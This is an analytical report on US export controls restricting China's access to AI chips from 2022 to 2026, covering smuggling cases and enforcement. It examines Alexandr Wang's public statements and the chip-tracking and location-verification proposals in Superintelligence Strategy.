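# Alexandr Wang on chip export controls and limiting China's computing power

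## US controls on AI chips for China, and how they are enforced

Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and led it until June 2025, when he left to become chief AI officer at Meta. Scale sold to leading American AI laboratories and the Pentagon, and Wang had testified to Congress about AI and China, so lawmakers saw him as knowledgeable about both the industry and its military customers. He has argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and should prevent China from obtaining restricted AI chips.

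The US government has changed its controls on AI chips for China at least once every year since October 2022, sometimes loosening them, so any statement about the controls needs a date.

### What a chip control does

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply and add large tables of numbers, doing many thousands of operations at a time. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023, peaks at roughly a thousand trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at 40% of that peak, one H100 would need almost 800 years to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, about the scale of the biggest models of 2023. Ten thousand of them would need about a month. The chips have to pass partial results to one another throughout the run, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of the chips. A country short of AI chips can still train models, but it will train smaller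 ones, or the same ones later.

Export controls are US rules that forbid, or require a licence for, the sale of listed goods to listed countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the controls on chips. It classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip's TPP is above the threshold, the exporter must apply for a licence and name the end user, meaning the company that will run the chip. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant can show why they should grant it. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application individually, so the outcome depends heavily on who the officials are.

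(Taiwanese factories make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, which might seem to put them out of reach of American law. BIS gets round this by claiming jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.)

### The rules since October 2022

The first broad controls, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its processing performance reached 4,800 and its links to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. The same rules restricted exports of the machines for making advanced chips, so that China could not simply build its own.

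The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a maker could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of the thresholds. Nvidia slowed the links on its two chips, left the processors almost unchanged, and legally sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800. A cluster of H800s loses some time to communication, but each chip computes about as fast as an H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought both chips under the controls. It also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to prevent anyone from reaching the same total performance by combining smaller processors. In January 2025 Wang claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek held about 50,000 H100s. H800s could have been imported legally in the year between the two rules, but H100s needed a licence throughout.

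In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, and to more types of chipmaking equipment. The new rules targeted China's own chip industry more than its imports of Nvidia's products.

The Biden administration's last step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the trained parameters of some closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, a law firm's summary. Close allies got generous exceptions, but most other countries faced limits on how much they could buy, partly because chips sold to them might be sent on to China. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the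 Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took a year and a half. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the 2023 rule's performance ceiling. The administration began requiring a licence to export it in April, then agreed in July to grant licences. In December President Trump approved the sale of the H200, a much stronger chip. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report by the news site The Information that the approval followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's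 chief executive, and that Nvidia agreed to give the US government 25% of the revenue.

The formal rule came on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for end users in China and Macau. The H200 is well within both limits. Its TPP is about the same as the H100's and more than three times the level that had required a licence since 2022. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the new limits and remain under presumption of denial.

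Under the rule, an exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States, and must certify that these exports will not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for re-exports to China from a third country and for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies. It expected the rule to bring about 100 extra licence applications a year.

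The Information, citing three unnamed people, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff in 2026 to speed up H200 approvals. Two of the three said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. But the approvals led to few deliveries. H200s piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission to import them, and in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped selling licensed chips from the H200's family to China. So by late 2026 Beijing's import restrictions were probably the tightest limit on legal H200 sales, and a count of American licences would overstate how much compute China gained from them.

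### The rule of November 2026

The rules so far deal mainly with where a chip goes. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing. This arrangement is known as remote access, and it had grown large. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access would account for nearly a third of China's advanced compute.

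On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule against it, in force from 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. At the H200's score, that threshold is roughly 760 chips, far fewer than the ten thousand in the example above, so a Chinese developer could not do a frontier training run under the limit at one site. It could not easily split the run across sites either, because the threshold covers "linked data centers" that share work. The rule also covers chips already abroad, so an operator that bought them for another purpose needs a licence to turn them over to Chinese customers later. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold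 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The second part of the rule concerns smuggling more than renting. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly. The rule also formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, about eighteen months after BIS stopped defending it.

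The rule has gaps, at least one of them deliberate. Chinese firms may still use foreign data centres for the recommendation systems behind online shops and social media. They may also still rent capacity inside the United States. That is odd for a rule meant to keep American compute from them, but perhaps defensible, since American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "significant but contestable", which suggests that some of this will end in court.

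The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text, unusually, to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile told Fox News that Congress had no need to legislate: "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced" (quoted in Stanciuc, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*, 2026).

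Congress disagrees, and lawmakers have been pressing at least four chip bills. One is the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track advanced processors to prevent smuggling, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, counts three bills in the package and names the AI Overwatch Act as its centrepiece. That act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, removing BIS's current discretion to license them. None of these measures was law as of 4 December.

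### Smuggling cases and the capacity to bring them

Chip smuggling is the illegal delivery of controlled chips to a barred buyer, usually through a third country. The first sale can look ordinary, so investigators learn little from the seller's paperwork about where the chips ended up.

The largest prosecution to produce a conviction so far this year concerns servers, which house the chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, beginning around October 2023. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*,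 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea is good evidence that a scheme existed, but it proves nothing against Liaw, and the $2.5 billion is the prosecutors' figure for the whole scheme.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is at a much earlier stage. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against either Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. Six days later, Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) issued a joint comment on the open investigation, which is uncommon, and said they were doing so to correct inaccurate information. The Justice Department is leading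 the investigation, which is criminal. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports, citing the authorities, that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed could turn out to be the biggest leak in the controls or something much less serious, but the allegation is still unproven, so its chips don't belong in a count of proven smuggling.

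How many such cases go unnoticed depends partly on how many people are looking for them. David Peters (2026), the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February that "our resources are spread thin" and that the volume and complexity of violations outpace those resources. The enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 to cover all controlled technologies and countries. The Super Micro indictment alone describes a trade worth almost thirty times that. The president requested a 123% increase in his 2026 budget, and Congress has since provided more money, which Peters said would go first to hiring, data analysis, training and partnerships abroad.

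Peters also pointed out that the arm more than pays for itself, with $192 million in penalties, over $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution in the same year. But the large settlements in the testimony were not for AI chips. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over exports of technology to blacklisted companies, and Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment. Both are established American firms with money and reputations to lose, unlike a shell company in a third country, so the record of fines is weak evidence of how well BIS can stop smugglers.

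For smugglers, the size of the penalty may matter less than the odds of getting caught. The maximum fine under the export control statute is about $374,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher, and Peters asked Congress to consider raising it. Leaving aside prison and forfeiture, if a smuggler's profit on each sale is half the server's price, a fine of twice the price wipes out that profit on average only if BIS catches at least one sale in four.

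## What Wang has said about chip controls

Wang often talks about China but rarely mentions export controls. When he does, it is usually in a sentence or two, in answer to a question. He has said much more about why compute matters, which is the best argument for the controls in his work, although he has mostly used it to ask for other things.

### The case for staying ahead in compute

Wang starts from the belief that AI will decide which country is strongest. In *The AI War and How to Win It*, an essay he posted in late November 2022, he predicted that whoever won at AI this decade would dominate economically and militarily for the next fifty years. He expected AI to outthink human commanders in battle within ten years. In Schneider's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, a mid-2024 interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, he went further, suggesting that advanced AI might make nuclear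 deterrence irrelevant because a country could use it to neutralise an enemy's arsenal.

In *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), a public conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he gave a reason why such a lead might last. He said that AI systems that are improving quickly will go on improving quickly, so the race might be winner-take-all. If a lead does compound, delaying China by even a year could matter a great deal, even if the controls leak and China eventually makes its own chips. Otherwise, a year's delay would set China back only a year. Wang's own account of the race fits this second possibility better. He put Chinese language models at most a year behind in 2022 and level with the American ones by 2025, so whatever lead the United States had was shrinking.

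Wang claims that AI progress rests on three inputs: compute, data and algorithms (the designs and training methods that turn the first two into a model). His favourite evidence is OpenAI's series of models from the first GPT to GPT-3. He told the CSIS audience that the developers kept the same basic algorithm and added more data and compute, and the models became far more capable. If progress works this way, limiting a rival country's inputs also limits its AI.

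Compute is probably easier to limit than data or algorithms. Researchers publish their algorithms, China can gather its own data, and a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make the best ones. In his *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), written testimony for the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April, Wang judged that the United States led on compute, China led on data, and the two countries were tied on algorithms.

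Put together, this is a serious argument. The United States has one clear lead in a contest that could decide the balance of power for decades, and the lead is in goods that American law can reach. It would be odd to sell that lead. But Wang didn't draw this conclusion himself, and he believed something else that weakens it. In the same testimony he wrote that the country that wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". If he is right about that, chip controls protect the American lead in an input that won't settle the matter. (Scale's business was data, which doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to be wary of how he ranked the three.)

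### What he said from 2022 to 2024

The 2022 essay came out about seven weeks after the first broad chip controls, and Wang mentioned neither chips nor controls in it. He wrote that "AI always boils down to data," and he wanted the Pentagon to make its data usable for AI, shift a quarter of its budget to AI-enabled capabilities by 2032, start several large AI programmes and train its personnel.

Wang's earliest remark on the controls seems to be from a House subcommittee hearing on military AI on 18 July 2023. According to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), he counted Nvidia being an American company as an advantage for the United States. Late in the hearing, the chairman, Mike Gallagher, said that loopholes still gave China access to the second-most-advanced chips, and asked for comment. Wang agreed, citing reports that ByteDance, the owner of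 TikTok, and other Chinese companies had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips that year. He said the United States needed to be "extremely careful and vigilant".

That was Wang's whole answer, given when the chairman was already out of time, and it contains no proposal. The purchases that worried him were probably legal, since BIS did not restrict the A800 and H800 until three months after the hearing. Another witness, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, said in his opening statement that Washington could and should do more to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and suggested limiting Chinese cloud services as the next step. BIS took a similar step in November 2026.

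At the same hearing, Representative Andy Kim asked how AI would spread compared with nuclear weapons. Wang thought its impact would be similar but that nearly everyone would have access to it in some form. He pointed to Falcon 40B, an open-weight model from the United Arab Emirates that anyone can download and run. Chip controls can't undo the release of a model that is already on the internet. Wang thought the United States' military data, which no public model had been trained on, could keep the country ahead.

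In December 2023, seven weeks after BIS tightened its chip export rules, Wang submitted a written statement to a Senate forum on AI and national security (*Written Statement by Alexandr Wang*, 2023). He again left out chips, and asked for $500 million to prepare government datasets for AI, $100 million for testing and $200 million for each military service to put AI into use.

In the 2024 interview with Schneider, Wang said American officials should track how good Huawei's chips were and how many it made, and start worrying if Nvidia's output fell to about three times Huawei's. He also thought that electricity, more than chips, would be the bottleneck in the medium term. Asked what he would tell policymakers if human-level AI were close, he called for "huge investments into chips" and even bigger ones into power, which would increase the American supply, but he didn't ask for any restriction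 on China's.

Wang worried more about theft. He said security at the private AI labs was so poor that the United States had no chance of winning until they fixed it. Theft would weaken chip controls, because a country that steals a trained model gets the result of a huge training run without owning the chips to do one. It would still need chips to run the model for many users, so the controls would still have some effect.

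### January to May 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Scale AI published an open letter from Wang to the president with five steps for winning what he called the AI war. The first was for the government to divide its AI spending more as industry did. Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. The other steps concerned the workforce, making federal agencies ready for AI, cheap energy, and safety rules that would not stifle innovation.

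Wang's letter does not mention export controls. This is his most telling omission, because a president can change the controls without Congress, and the new administration had yet to decide whether to keep Biden's Diffusion Rule, which was only days old. The omission suggests that controls were not among Wang's top priorities.

Wang discussed the export controls on CNBC that same week. The interviewer asked whether Chinese executives were right that they could match American AI without the most powerful chips. "Yes and no," Wang replied, according to GoTranscript, a transcription service. He said Chinese labs had more H100s than people thought. His understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000, which it couldn't discuss because having them broke the US controls. He added that the controls would limit what DeepSeek could do from then on. This was the most confidence he expressed in the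 controls that year, but he didn't ask for stricter ones.

In March, Scale AI published a summary of its reply to the White House's request for advice on the federal AI Action Plan. Under the heading "Protect," the company advised the administration to review all current export controls before adding any, and to put new emphasis on enforcing the existing ones. Under "Promote," it argued that countries asked to choose American technology over Chinese should get full access to it, which is hard to reconcile with the Diffusion Rule's limits on how many chips most countries could buy.

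Scale's recommendations here are the only specific advice on export controls that either the company or Wang gave in these years. They are moderate, since asking for a comprehensive review first suggests that Scale did not want tighter rules quickly, and asking for more enforcement suggests that it did not want looser ones. The call for enforcement also looks sensible in hindsight, because BIS told Congress a year later that its resources were thin. In the same month as Scale's recommendations, Wang co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes closer tracking of high-end chips, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

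At the hearing on 9 April, Wang testified that the United States should Dominate, Unleash, Innovate and Promote. He had dropped the Protect heading and its advice on export controls, and the new first pillar was about data. He mentioned the controls once, when describing China's progress. He said they had helped the United States keep its lead in compute "for the time being", but that Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC were closing the gap quickly. He also noted that Chinese authors had published half of the world's papers on foundational chip research between 2018 and 2023, against 22% for American authors.

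The Japan Times summarized his requests to Congress that day as a national data reserve, enough power for data centres and no patchwork of state AI laws. The setting partly explains why he didn't recommend export controls. The committee had called the hearing, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), to discuss energy, and a different House committee handles export controls. The omission is therefore less significant here than in the letter to Trump.

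Three weeks later, on 1 May, Gregory Allen of CSIS asked him for his thoughts on chip controls, saying he had taken "a pretty strong position" in the past on tools of this kind. Wang didn't object to the description, though it overstates the position in his testimony and letter. He called the controls "a complicated topic". He told the CSIS audience that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen came from labs with far less compute than American ones but were still on par with the best American models, so compute alone would not decide the race. He said that "we" had perhaps oversimplified the problem in the past by saying "if we win on compute, we win globally".

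He then questioned how much leverage compute gave the United States, citing an analysis that found Huawei's newest system outperformed Nvidia's but used much more electricity, which China has in abundance. He didn't say what this should mean for the controls. He also took no side on the licence requirement the administration had just introduced for Nvidia's H20, or on the Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect two weeks later.

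### Did DeepSeek have 50,000 H100s?

Wang gave no source for the figure, and "my understanding is" suggests he had heard it from someone else. He did have first-hand knowledge of DeepSeek's models, because Scale had just tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions it helped create. He reported that DeepSeek's R1 was roughly level with the best American model, but you can infer very little about a model's hardware from a test score. Scale's customers also included DeepSeek's American competitors, for whom a hidden stock of banned chips was a more comfortable explanation than better engineering. The claim could still be true, but Wang's standing in the industry can't substitute for evidence.

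The usual objection to his figure is that DeepSeek needed so little compute. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the company reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model on the level of GPT-4 for just $5.6 million. If an hour on one chip costs two dollars, $5.6 million buys 2.8 million chip-hours, which 2,000 chips would use in about two months and 50,000 chips in less than two and a half days. At first glance, that looks like the budget of a company with a few thousand chips.

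But the comparison fails because the $5.6 million is the cost of one training run, while Wang was talking about all the chips DeepSeek owned. Allen pointed out in written testimony to the House science committee that the figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, the fine-tuning after it and the compute needed to serve users. A lab with 50,000 chips could report the same cost for the same run, so DeepSeek's figure is not evidence for or against Wang's.

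Wang claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, that they were H100s, and that having them broke US rules. The number could be right even if the other two claims are wrong. The H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, was legal to import until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal when Wang spoke. DeepSeek could also have rented H100s abroad, which the rules at the time did not clearly forbid. Someone who loosely called all of these chips H100s could reach a large total that included no smuggled chips.

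Smuggling on that scale was plausible, though. At about $25,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion, half the value of the trade that prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. If they are right, large numbers of controlled chips were reaching China in these years. That would make Wang's claim more plausible than it may have seemed in January 2025, but it wouldn't show where any of the chips went. The claim remains unproven, and the evidence is weakest for the part about illegality, which needs the most support.

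### A change of mind or a change of emphasis

In January Wang thought the controls would hold DeepSeek back, and in May he doubted that compute would decide the race. This was not much of a retreat on policy, since he hadn't called for new controls in January and didn't call for looser ones in May. He had also been saying since 2022 that data mattered most, so his remark at CSIS that "it's a three-variable equation" was not a new view.

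His explanation of DeepSeek's success did change. In January, asked how China had caught up, he said that its labs had more chips than people realised. On that account, DeepSeek is evidence that compute matters, and stopping the leaks should slow China down. In May he used DeepSeek as evidence that a lab can reach the frontier with much less compute, thanks to better algorithms and data, and he didn't mention the 50,000 H100s. Both accounts can be true, since a lab with 50,000 H100s might still have had far fewer chips than its American rivals. But the January account gives more reason to think the controls can work than the May account does, and the more chips DeepSeek had, the less its success supports what he said in May.

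Wang probably changed his mind about how much a lead in compute is worth, but his policy advice stayed about the same. His April testimony, with its qualifier "for the time being", falls between the CNBC interview and the CSIS remarks. The CSIS remarks don't make him an opponent of the controls, and advocates who quote only the CNBC interview leave out his later, more considered statements.

That record stops with his move to Meta the following month. He leads the company's Superintelligence Labs, according to *Alexandr Wang*, his profile on Meta's website. A brief web search found nothing he has said about chip controls since the move. He may have had no occasion to comment, or may now leave trade policy to others at the company. Statements by Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, don't establish his view. His last known position is therefore the one he gave at CSIS, before the H200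 sales, the remote access rule and nearly everything else now in dispute.

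## Tracking chips in Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025, between his CNBC interview and his April testimony, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper covers chip controls in much more detail than Wang has on his own. It proposes a three-part strategy for states to prepare for AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Deterrence is the threat that rivals will sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI, a standoff the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Nonproliferation means keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means strengthening a country's economy and armed forces with AI, partly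 by making chips at home.

Superintelligence Strategy treats chip tracking as part of nonproliferation. It uses the term "compute security" for knowing where high-end AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. The paper urges governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make, largely determine what their owner can build, and are physical objects that an inspector can count or weigh. As evidence of the chips' importance, the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used on a model and its benchmark scores.

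(They also call compute "the dominant factor driving AI performance", though Wang on his own has put data first. With three authors, it's hard to know how much of the paper reflects his own view.)

### One shipment, from sale to disposal

Under the scheme proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an American company that wanted to sell 2,000 AI chips to a data centre in Singapore would apply for a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer already plans. Existing controls work in a similar way, but this scheme would also keep a record of the chips for their whole lifetime. If the data centre later sold 500 of them to a company in Malaysia, that sale would be added to the record. Companies with a good history might not need a licence, but they would still have to report every resale or move.

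Once the chips are running, inspectors visit and compare what they find with the record. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras show that the chips are still there. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for more enforcement officers for these inspections and predicts that satellite images will reveal undeclared data centres.

New firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could also let the chips do some of the checking. For location verification, a chip could measure signal delays from several known places and work out its position to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. The firmware could also require fresh cryptographic permission from time to time for the chip to keep working, and it could block connections to chips outside an approved list, which would make it hard to build a large cluster from stolen chips.

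If the 500 chips went to China instead of Malaysia, inspectors in Malaysia would find them missing, the signal delays would not match that location, and the chips would shut down or fail to renew their permission. The company that diverted them would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases. If the chips stayed in Malaysia, officials would verify that the owner had put them out of use once they became obsolete, so that nobody could write them off on paper and resell them.

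Superintelligence Strategy predicts that the firmware would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but it doesn't claim that this would stop all smuggling. It presents the firmware as a supplement to export controls.

The nonproliferation part has two other measures, information security and AI security. Information security means protecting research ideas and model weights (a model's trained parameters) from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who would leak them. AI security means adding safeguards to models so that they resist malicious use and stay under human control.

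### Rogue actors and China

Superintelligence Strategy uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, not China. Wang and his co-authors hope that if the United States starts treating chips like fissile material, China will do the same, because neither country gains from terrorists having the chips. They cite the Nunn–Lugar programme as a precedent. Through it, the United States helped Russia secure uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet collapse.

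Superintelligence Strategy advises against trying to make AI companies secure against Chinese spies. It argues that this would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of research staff at most American AI companies. The paper would accept several responsible states having AI that could be used as a weapon.

Nonproliferation, as *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term, is a different goal from denying chips to China to preserve an American lead. If China bought a million chips openly and guarded them well, nonproliferation would have succeeded even though denial had failed.

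But Wang and his co-authors do care how many chips China gets. They reject a hands-off strategy that would let companies sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. Their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. They also list export controls in a diagram of measures for competitiveness and expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has.

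Their main worry about that balance is Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. A Chinese invasion would cut off the West's supply and could give China a decisive advantage, so they want governments to subsidise factories at home. They then announce a turn to "a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the next section is about visas for AI scientists. The published chapter has no section on denying chips to China, though perhaps they cut one. As published, the paper supports a crackdown on smuggling to China much better than it supports a general policy of holding China back.

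The two goals seem compatible under MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state close to dominating the others would invite sabotage, from hacking up to strikes on its data centres. A modest American lead needn't provoke that. China could also tolerate having fewer chips, since it doesn't need equal compute to disable an American data centre. A shortage of chips would make China less able to seek dominance itself.

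The goals are compatible only while the lead stays small enough for China to tolerate. Wang has said that the race might be winner-take-all. If Chinese leaders believe that too, they could reasonably see chip controls as part of an American bid for dominance, and MAIM predicts that they would respond with sabotage. Superintelligence Strategy also warns that a rival may act early, before it loses the chance, and a chip shortage could make China think it has less time. Nobody knows how large a lead China would tolerate. The paper calls setting thresholds for escalation a "wicked problem", one without a clean technical solution.

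### Does dangerous AI need many chips?

Tracking chips stops a terrorist group only if the group needs many of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that more compute has made models better across fifteen orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that each year's best model will need many chips, but a particular dangerous ability may come to need fewer, because researchers keep finding algorithms that do the same work with less compute.

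Superintelligence Strategy doesn't estimate how quickly the compute needed for a task falls, but an example shows how much the rate could matter. Suppose a task needs a sixth as much compute each year as it did the year before. If it takes 100,000 chips today, it will take about 16,700 of the same chips next year, 2,800 in two years and 460 in three. At $25,000 a chip, the hardware cost falls from $2.5 billion to less than $12 million. A cluster of 460 H200s would also fall below the licensing threshold in the remote access rule. A slower, threefold reduction each year would only delay the problem, since the task would still need just 460 chips after nearly five years.

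This is where the comparison with uranium is weakest, since a kilogram of uranium doesn't become six times as useful every year.

At first, tracking adds little against terrorists, because no terrorist group can spend $2.5 billion on chips. By the time a group can afford the chips it needs, it may need too few for inspectors to notice. Tracking probably does the most good between those two points, against a pariah state that could pay for several thousand chips. Delaying such a state by a few years would be worthwhile, particularly if governments used the time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

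Superintelligence Strategy calls for several lines of defence rather than relying on chips alone. It also suggests that AI systems could one day inspect data centres and report only whether anyone there is building a destabilising model. It says this could help in "the far future", when AI development needs less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, that future is not very far off.

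Open-weight models make the problem worse because someone who downloads one doesn't have to train their own. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes. A single server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is enough to run the model, and no licensing regime will reliably keep one server from a determined buyer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publicly releasing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because nobody can undo a release. It proposes an international agreement against releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Such an agreement would do more than chip tracking to keep this kind of AI from terrorists, but it would have to include China, where companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the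 weights of their models.

### Can anyone count the chips?

Chips are easier to count than most goods because most sit in large data centres. But many left the United States before anyone planned to track them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people to look for them all. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Jensen Huang of Nvidia told senators on 3 December he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips. American records also leave out the chips Huawei makes.

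Location verification could help with new American chips. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply four milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 400 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. As an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner explains, extra delay only widens the area where the chip might be, and the delay is itself suspicious.

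The method depends on the signature, which comes from a security module inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to answer the messages and send the chip elsewhere. An error of a few hundred kilometres is harmless for a chip in Singapore, but it could hide a move into China from Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the border. Location checks also don't prevent remote access, which data centres can police only by knowing who their customers are.

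In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements proposed in Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is not strong evidence, because the representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia didn't comment, and he sponsors the bill.

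Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This evidence makes it hard to call tracking infeasible. A fairer criticism is that it is untested, because a system that works for cooperative customers may not work against smugglers trying to evade it.

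### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would have required makers of AI chips to include location verification before exporting them. The sponsors wanted to stop smuggling to China. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes location verification, but its nonproliferation part leaves aside the goal of keeping chips from China.

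The bill is milder than the scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Foster first planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a later draft that left out consumer hardware, avoided mandatory kill switches and put off more invasive measures until after a feasibility study. Without a way to disable chips, officials would be alerted when one vanished from Malaysia, but it would keep working in China. The alert would still help them find the seller and block the next shipment.

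The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department may choose periodic audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a data centre could hide things before the auditors arrived. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal experience, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by making its audits random.

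The act was still not law in early December 2026. According to Faisal, Tim Scott's support was the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act will probably pass in some form, but a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the defence bill a year earlier after Nvidia lobbied against it.

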